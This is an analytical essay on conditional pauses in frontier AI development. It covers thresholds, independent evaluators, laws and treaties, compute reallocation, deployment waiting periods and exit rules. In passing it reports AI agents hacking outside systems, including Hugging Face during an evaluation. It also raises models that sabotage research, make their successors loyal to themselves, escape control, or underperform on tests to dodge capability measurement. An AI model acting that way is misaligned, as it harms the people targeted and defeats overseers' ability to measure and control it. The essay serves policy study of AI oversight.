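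A model could pass the second test without being dangerous. In that case, Forethought suggests pausing while a few employees use the model in a randomized trial of its effect on their productivity. If the company then decided to continue, it would review the decision monthly for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause. A false alarm would then cause a limited delay, which makes it easier to set the trigger low enough to avoid missing a dangerous model.

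Companies already make a similar trade-off in their products. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattack tasks, Anthropic gave its filters a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. A mistakenly blocked request may delay a user by a few minutes, but a mistaken pause could set a company back by months, so the pressure to narrow the margin is much greater. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to write new tests if a trigger proved too cautious. This corrects false alarms, but a company whose training is on hold also has a strong incentive to decide that a valid alarm was false.

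### Progress during the pause

A safety margin large enough for the period before a halt may run out during the halt. Suppose a model fails a test, and regulators respond by banning training runs that use more than a fifth of that model's computing power. A permitted run could match the failed model after about 18 months if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or after about nine months if they become nine times as efficient each year. People outside the leading companies could also improve models that are already public without a large training run.

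In the 2023 debate, one argument against relying on a conditional pause was that a model could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Defenders replied that an unconditional pause has the same problem, because algorithms can improve during either kind of pause. They wanted evaluators to keep testing the strongest models during the pause, so that regulators could tighten the limits and companies could withdraw a released model if users pushed it past the threshold. This plan would also require companies to keep the weights private, because they can't withdraw a model once its weights are public.

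The reply is right that better algorithms can undermine unconditional pauses as well as conditional ones. But an unconditional pause starts earlier, when models are further from the danger level, so it has a larger margin. This matters most to people who expect ability to rise suddenly. Lowering the trigger for a conditional pause would widen its margin, but existing models may already have met a trigger that is low enough, and then the conditional pause would also have to start now.

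## Who declares a threshold crossed, and with what authority

A test result can lead to a pause only after somebody with authority declares that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2026, Anthropic itself wrote the threshold for automated research, collected most of the evidence, chose what to redact and announced the crossing. An outside evaluator, a regulator or an international body would be more independent, but that would help only if it had access to the same information as the company and could make the company stop.

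### Company leaders and boards

A company's leaders have the best information and can act on it fastest. They can read the training records, question the researchers and stop a run the same day. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the oversight arrangements in the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, must both approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk.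 Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have required the board to sign off on any model above a set capability level.

The same leaders have the most to lose from a declaration. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since a declaration could bring very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Dropping the general promise to pause made an honest declaration less damaging to the company, but it also means that a declaration now stops much less of the company's work.

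Executives may ignore employees who see a danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If executives ignore their own framework, the board can overrule them and employees can resign or go public, but the framework gives outsiders no power to enforce it.

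### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access to a company's systems. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of embedded evaluators, who would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started. It was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

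Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in the French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR's October assessment of research acceleration included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

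These terms are a clear improvement on the earlier ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

Deeper access also changes what an evaluator can conclude. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accepts the February 2026 risk report's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but it bases this on METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research, not on the evidence Anthropic presented. A lack of public reports can support such a conclusion only after outsiders have been using the model for a while. When METR later judged the July models, it could draw on private data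 from inside the company.

METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. If the company rejects a finding, METR can publish it and hope that customers, investors or legislators care. Soon after METR's November reports, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although the timing alone doesn't show that the reports prompted the announcement.

#### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it. Supervisors in the United States can also issue formal orders, fine a bank and remove its managers. Karpf thinks that without such powers the arrangement will look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before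 the fraud came out.

Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for $80,000 will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic pays evaluators as much as its own staff, the evaluators depend on it from the start.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

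Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but not friendships or future jobs. METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which is a better record than its critics would predict. However, those findings did Anthropic little harm. An evaluator whose report could halt a major training run would face far more pressure, and nobody has tested METR's independence in that situation.

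The critics are right about authority, but supervisors with legal power may still not use it in time. When the Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, it found its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Pledges to governments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments amount to a complete conditional pause. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them, and to assess whether a model had breached those thresholds. "In the extreme", each promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The signatories came from several countries, including China (Zhipu AI).

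Each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own models and declares whether a threshold has been crossed. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them has to agree with the result. A company that breaks the promise faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Not every signatory clearly followed through. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, by early 2026.

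The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has more to do with checking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, together with President Trump. They agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems
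- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Seoul signatories promised to stop but did not agree to have an independent judge decide when they must. The accord provides for an independent judge but sets no threshold and does not commit companies to stopping. If an auditor reported that a model had become extremely dangerous, the board committee could decide to "remediate" this with another monitoring tool while training continued.

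Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its signatories left open the possibility of making its measures law. Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### What current law can order

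California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model can pose a catastrophic risk and what protections it will then apply. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and must not make false statements about its risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the legislature agreed to remove that clause.

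Under these laws, a company can be fined for violating a framework that was previously voluntary, but the company still writes the framework. A company that had promised to stop at a threshold would have to keep that promise or formally change it, while one that had promised only to publish a report would just have to publish it.

The European Union's code of practice fills in the details of the AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs the code decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and continues developing, releasing or using a model only if the risk stays within that level. Otherwise, it has to add protections and reassess the model, or keep it off the market. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the AI Act applies to everyone who offers such models in Europe. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself if it suspects a serious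 risk.

| Law | What the developer must do at a threshold | What officials can order | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Whatever its published framework requires | No halt | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Whatever its published framework requires | No halt | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Reduce the risk to the level it set as acceptable, or hold the model back | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model in the EU | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

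The California fine equals two and a half years of one junior employee's pay, by Karpf's figure. The European fine could be large enough to matter to any company. But the Commission's strongest powers concern the European market, so they would do little to stop a company from training a model in the United States and using it only for its own research. This is a serious gap because automated research is the threshold that worries people most in 2026.

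### Proposals for stronger laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both want the federal government to play a larger role. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that democratic processes should settle the main choices about frontier AI, and notes that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no company can match. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the blueprint for listing obligations without saying what has to be in place to carry them out.

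In June, Amodei called for the government to have a veto over dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's detailed proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to hire independent evaluators and publish regular risk reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) explains that Anthropic also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, because a company could otherwise look for the most lenient one.

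In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Finally, it would pace frontier development as a whole by barring developers from training or deploying a model past a capability threshold unless its safety had improved to match. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying a small speed limit of its own, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

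A law like this would make a conditional pause enforceable, but an official would have to decide whether safety had kept up with capabilities, and nobody has a scale for safety comparable to the scores used for general ability. The law could instead list the safeguards required at each threshold, as company frameworks do. Compliance would be easier to check, but the list might miss dangers that legislators hadn't thought of.

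Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants people to be able to sue companies that fail to take reasonable care, even if those companies comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both. The lawsuits would give courts a part in the decision, but usually only after somebody had been harmed.

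The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress would therefore make most of the decision in advance. An official applying the ban would have to decide whether a system has a listed trait, which is a narrower question than whether its safeguards are good enough.

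The traits are difficult to choose. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI systems that already exist. If so, the condition for the ban has already been met, and the bill is closer to an unconditional pause. Its supporters may see that as an advantage. Casar has also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

### The dispute over self-regulation

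Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere, but objects that he expects the AI industry to regulate itself and asks the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already performs, which gives the company an advantage over its rivals. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather see regulators use their existing powers, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also thinks that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves, according to Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*.

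Amodei's November proposals address part of this criticism, since they would legally require embedded evaluators and let the government block a model. Karpf could still object to a company's chief executive drafting the rules. But a rule can help Anthropic and also make a disaster less likely, so Anthropic's stake in the proposals is a reason to examine them closely rather than reject them.

One argument against giving the government the power to declare a threshold crossed is that it may not want to use it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration's proposed national framework would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework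 for AI 2026*. An official who opposes regulation might never declare a threshold crossed, and companies could cite the official's silence as proof that their models were safe.

The opposite danger is that officials would use the power for other purposes. Amodei is unpopular among Trump's supporters, and a White House that could halt one company's training run might pick its targets for political reasons. Secrecy would make this harder to detect. In August 2026, the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models (Fortune, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complains that a handful of large companies will learn the standards while everyone else has to guess.

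These are good reasons to limit what any one official can do, but much weaker reasons to leave the decision with the companies, which have a financial interest in every case. A law could divide the work by having evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, report whether a model had met a published threshold. If it had, the activity would stop automatically for a short time, and a regulator would have to defend any halt beyond that in court. An official who wanted to ignore the danger would then have to overrule the evaluators publicly, and one who wanted to punish a company would first need the evaluators to find that its model had met the threshold.

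### Treaties

No national law can stop a developer in another country. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Developers whose models exceeded a set amount of training compute would come under strict oversight, and auditors would examine the model, its security and the way the company is run. The treaty would ideally cover military and government projects as well as companies, and would need both the United States and China as members.

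Here, computing power only determines which models get a close look, so an imprecise threshold does less damage than in MIRI's proposal, where exceeding the limit is enough to stop a run. The hard decision is what level of risk is unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactors of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. The AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1 percent per month is about 11 percent per year, more than a thousand times as high. American and Chinese institutes could start from positions at least that far apart.

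The institutes would also be judging their own countries' companies. An American institute might hesitate to stop a leading American company, while a Chinese institute might be quick to stop it. The treaty would need a voting rule for such cases, plus a way to make a government enforce a decision it had voted against. Existing institutes have nothing like this authority. The UK's AISI, for example, is not a regulator and relies on companies to give it access.

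#### Breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 sets a threshold based on breakout time, a concept from arms control. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough material for a bomb, to at least a year. The proposal would limit AI capability to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team breaking the rules would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous model, meaning one that could fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack.

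The long period is meant to absorb errors in the estimate. If the true breakout time were a third of the estimate, a three-year target would still leave governments a year to notice and respond, while a one-year target would leave four months. Breakout time also accounts for how AI speeds up AI research, which a fixed capability threshold misses. A model that is harmless in itself can still shorten the route to a dangerous one.

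The target is already hard to meet. Under the proposal's assumptions, the leading models are one to two years from fully automated self-improvement at the current pace, and the best models with public weights are six to eight months behind them. Even if companies destroyed their most advanced models, a rogue team could start from the public ones and get there in 18 months (12 + 6) to 32 months (24 + 8) at that pace, which barely reaches the target. Governments would therefore also have to limit the number of chips anyone could hold, to slow progress from the public models.

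The authority in charge would need unusual powers. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, every permitted model would be closer to the danger level. The authority might then have to lower the threshold and order companies to destroy previously legal models. It would need enough access to notice such changes, and it would have to act on a forecast, since no model would yet have done anything dangerous.

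The Iran nuclear agreement also shows that verifying compliance does not guarantee that the parties will stay in an agreement. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, but the United States still withdrew in 2018.

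## What stops during a pause

Once someone with authority declares that a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to know which activities to stop. But people use "pause" for anything from holding back a product to halting nearly all frontier research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, finds the newer term "pacing" no clearer. Leicht argues that because nobody has settled how pacing would work, opponents attack plans that its supporters don't have, and supporters promise benefits that might never come.

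### Which danger each halt addresses

| What stops | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Misuse by customers, and rivals who train their own models on the new model's answers | Theft of the weights, and anything the model does inside the company |
| All internal use except safety testing | Sabotage by the model, and faster research with its help | Theft, and accidents during the tests |
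| Use of the model for capability research | AI speeding up its own development | Misuse, theft, and sabotage of the company's other work |
| Further training | A more capable model | Whatever existing models can already do, and the discovery of better training methods |
| All frontier capability research | New dangerous abilities, whether they come from bigger training runs or better methods | Existing models, and developers outside the halt |

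A halt to public release does very little to limit automated research. Staff can keep using the model to build its successor, and the company could give its researchers the chips that would have served customers. A release halt also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal evaluation. A ban on internal use that exempted testing might not have prevented it either.

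*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a ban on internal use could work. During training, a developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints. Before using one, the developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The hash makes it hard to test one version and then use another. In an emergency, the auditor could lift the restriction on a named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

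The developer could continue training the model while waiting for a checkpoint to pass its tests. annawang worries that if the wait also blocked training, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused. But if training continues, the company will probably have a stronger checkpoint that has not passed its tests by the time the first one does.

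### The AI Futures Project's options

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for the US government. Three restrict particular activities, while the fourth, a ceiling on estimated risk, leaves each company to decide what to stop.

#### All computing power for customers

Under the simplest option, companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Chips that customers didn't need would sit idle. The companies would keep earning money but could not train anything. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose this with essentially no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

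In its strict form, the rule would also stop any safety research that needs the companies' chips. An exception for safety research would be desirable, but someone would have to distinguish it from capability research, and much work involves both.

Auditors with employee-like access would check that work recorded as customer service really was customer service. This would be hard because a company could have an outside firm use its model to produce training data and then buy the data. The firm's use would look like ordinary customer traffic. The company could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. It thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this rule if the penalties were harsh enough.

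Some progress would continue even with full compliance. Companies could generate training data and store it for later, and they could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

#### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Another option is to set minimum shares of a company's computing power for certain uses. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must use at least 70 percent to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 to make its models more capable.

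The publication rule is meant to spare auditors from judging what counts as safety research. A company that used the 25 percent for capability research would bear the full cost and then have to share the results with its competitors. But if it had to publish everything, it might keep its best models and code out of its safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement produced safety research without too much capability progress.

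A limit set as a fixed percentage of a company's computing power becomes looser as the company buys chips. If computing power tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, 5 percent of the total after two years would equal 45 percent of the company's original computing power. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly. That gives companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, but the project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks.

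*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) developed the idea in more detail that November. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the total, while the share used for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

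The logs alone would not be enough to verify a slowdown. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, judge that the basic audit would not be reliable once companies had a strong incentive to cheat. Their main worries are computing power outside the company's accounts and capability research under another label, both of which can happen without any intent to deceive. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using the permitted 5 percent for capability research could be using 11 percent, more than twice the limit. A 15 percent cap would be easier to enforce, because the same error would mean the company was using 21 percent, which is over the cap by less than half.

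A law that treated everything an AI company does as capability work would cause fewer disputes over what counts. Westover and Sheffield agree that this definition would be hard to evade, but they prefer a narrower one because it would let companies use their remaining computing power for safety work and for serving customers, which spreads the benefits of AI and knowledge of what it can do.

The AI Futures Project modeled the 70 and 25 percent minimums as if they began when AI had fully automated software engineering. It assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of the computing power. Most of the extra time in the projection comes while models are still relatively weak, but the group would rather have it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more to help with safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent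 cap on capability research starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to set up something more durable.

It's unclear how much of a pause's benefit would come from slowing capability research and how much from doing more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator can take computing power for extra safety research from customers or from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. Cutting capability research as well, under the best rule tested, lowers it by less than one more percentage point.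 But the regulator must ensure that every capability milestone is reached by a deadline, so the result doesn't cover long halts. The result also depends on how readily computing power turns into useful safety research, which nobody knows.

#### Older models for research

The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. They could train and sell newer models in the meantime, so the public would have each model before the company's own researchers could use it. The delay would also postpone any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

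The rule becomes stricter when progress speeds up. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, the newest model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old model can. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is about 4.8. The AI Futures Project expects faster progress than with the minimum shares while models are weak, and slower progress once they are strong. The project suggests that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, since they should expect it to have little effect.

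Auditors would have to look at what the newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade. A company could also run a new model on chips that the auditors didn't know about, so Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about which models researchers may use needs a verified account of the company's computing power.

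In August, the AI Futures Project recommended either the minimum shares or the age rule. By November, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favored combining a cap with an age rule if politically feasible, because a cap slows research immediately while an age rule does more in the long term.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei described several restrictions that Anthropic had placed on itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

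Anthropic's version of the age rule is a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research, with an exemption for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep pace with its competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

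Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its models' weights and improve alignment. It used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were moving. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

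The hold on general release lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The hold alone would still let Anthropic's staff use a new model freely, but Anthropic separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

#### How much delay they would cause

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of waiting periods, generously assuming they would apply to every small improvement in an AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

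| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. The delay is still modest, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a company finishes a new model every 60 days, a 14-day wait leaves its researchers with the newest model for 46 of those days, while a 60-day wait keeps them always one model behind. Gould and Bostock point out that neither wait would give the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

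The six-week training delay has even less effect in the model. Lifland projects that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research would continue during the delay, so a training run starting in January could use better methods than one starting in November. The delay may still be worthwhile for security, because no one can steal the new AI system before it is trained, and the company would have more time to protect it.

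All these projections come from one group's model and are highly uncertain, so the exact number of days deserves little weight. The broad pattern is more credible: a lasting limit on all capability research slows progress much more than postponing a single training run.

#### Which of them had a trigger

Only the 14-day wait has a clear trigger for future models. It applies when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and doesn't depend on a test of whether the model is dangerous.

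The training delay had no trigger. Amodei said it was not due to any incident or credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted to hold Anthropic to "a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei could extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The release hold seems to rest on a similar judgment, that the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, rather than on a threshold Anthropic had announced beforehand.

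## Exit conditions and resumption

Anthropic will decide for itself when its misuse classifiers are good enough to end its hold on general release. That may work for one company's products, but a longer halt across many companies needs an exit rule, written before the halt begins, that specifies what somebody must show, and to whom, before development resumes.

Without such a rule, a halt may end simply because the losses from waiting have grown too large. Companies lose revenue and staff while competitors outside the halt catch up, and they become willing to accept almost any argument for resuming. Governments would face the same pressure. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, and says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That is also an exit condition, but it depends on China's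 progress, so it could end the halt when models were no safer than at the start.

A halt can also outlast its purpose. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that governments usually extend temporary bans, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to end, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. The campaign group PauseAI wants an indefinite pause, but its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that AI development could become taboo or illegal altogether, and recommends clearly stating the conditions for resuming it.

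Existing treaties offer little help with wording exit conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None has specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its goal. Their exit provisions mainly cover how a country may leave early.

### Four kinds of exit rule

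The main kinds differ in who has to prove something, and in what happens if nobody can.

| Exit rule | Who bears the burden of proof | If the evidence stays inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Named safeguards | The developer, who must show that the listed protections are in place | Development resumes once the list is complete, even if nobody knows whether the list is sufficient |
| Accepted safety case | The developer, who must show that going ahead is acceptably safe | The halt continues |
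| Fixed term | Whoever wants to extend the halt | The halt ends |
| Vote or consensus to resume | Whoever wants to resume | The halt continues |

Company policies usually use named safeguards as the condition for resuming, since these are relatively easy to check, but they often leave the details open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Meta clearly commits to stopping development until it has sufficient controls, and describes a four-step process for the pause. Meta does not explain in detail how it would stop development and contain the model, or when it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta also promises to pause while it investigates whether barriers to a catastrophe remain. Because Meta runs the investigation itself, it could end the pause by concluding that the barriers remain.

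A safety case is a more demanding condition for resuming. Engineers have used safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power, and Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. For an AI company that wants to resume training, the main claim might be that the next run will not lead to a catastrophe. Supporting claims might be that thieves can't steal the model, that users can't extract dangerous help from it, and that it can't escape the company's control. The company would back each claim with evidence, and a reviewer would look for flaws. The reviewer should be less confident in the whole case than in any one supporting claim. If the three claims are independent and the reviewer is 95 percent confident in each, the confidence that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 86 percent.

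The halt continues until the reviewer is satisfied, so the decision to resume depends on the reviewer's standards. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with an approved safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI company eager to restart would be tempted to do much the same.

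A fixed term avoids arguments about whether anyone has met the condition, because the pause ends on a set date. Finke points out that developers who expect the halt to lapse can spend it preparing for a burst of development, and that the expiry date gives lobbyists an obvious target. A term can also run out when nobody thinks the danger has passed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term. The two countries extended it by five years only days before it ran out in 2021, and it expired in 2026 without a replacement. AI Impacts' prediction that bans get extended seems more plausible for a national law than for a treaty, which needs every side's consent to continue.

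A vote on ending a halt can favor either side, depending on whether members vote to resume development or to extend the halt. The question they answer also matters. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years with and without the halt. Governments might weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being bound by its answer. The council could instead judge solutions to a list of specific problems that the governments had agreed on beforehand, like the prize problems in mathematics.

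Finke's recommendation combines several of these rules. An agreement to limit training compute would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The member countries would then have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The five years would give people time to write a better rule than they could today, but countries that can't agree on an exit may not agree on an extension either. The agreement would then end without anyone having shown that lifting the limit was safe.

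### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The best-known consensus-based exit rule comes from the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an accompanying American poll in which 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated development.

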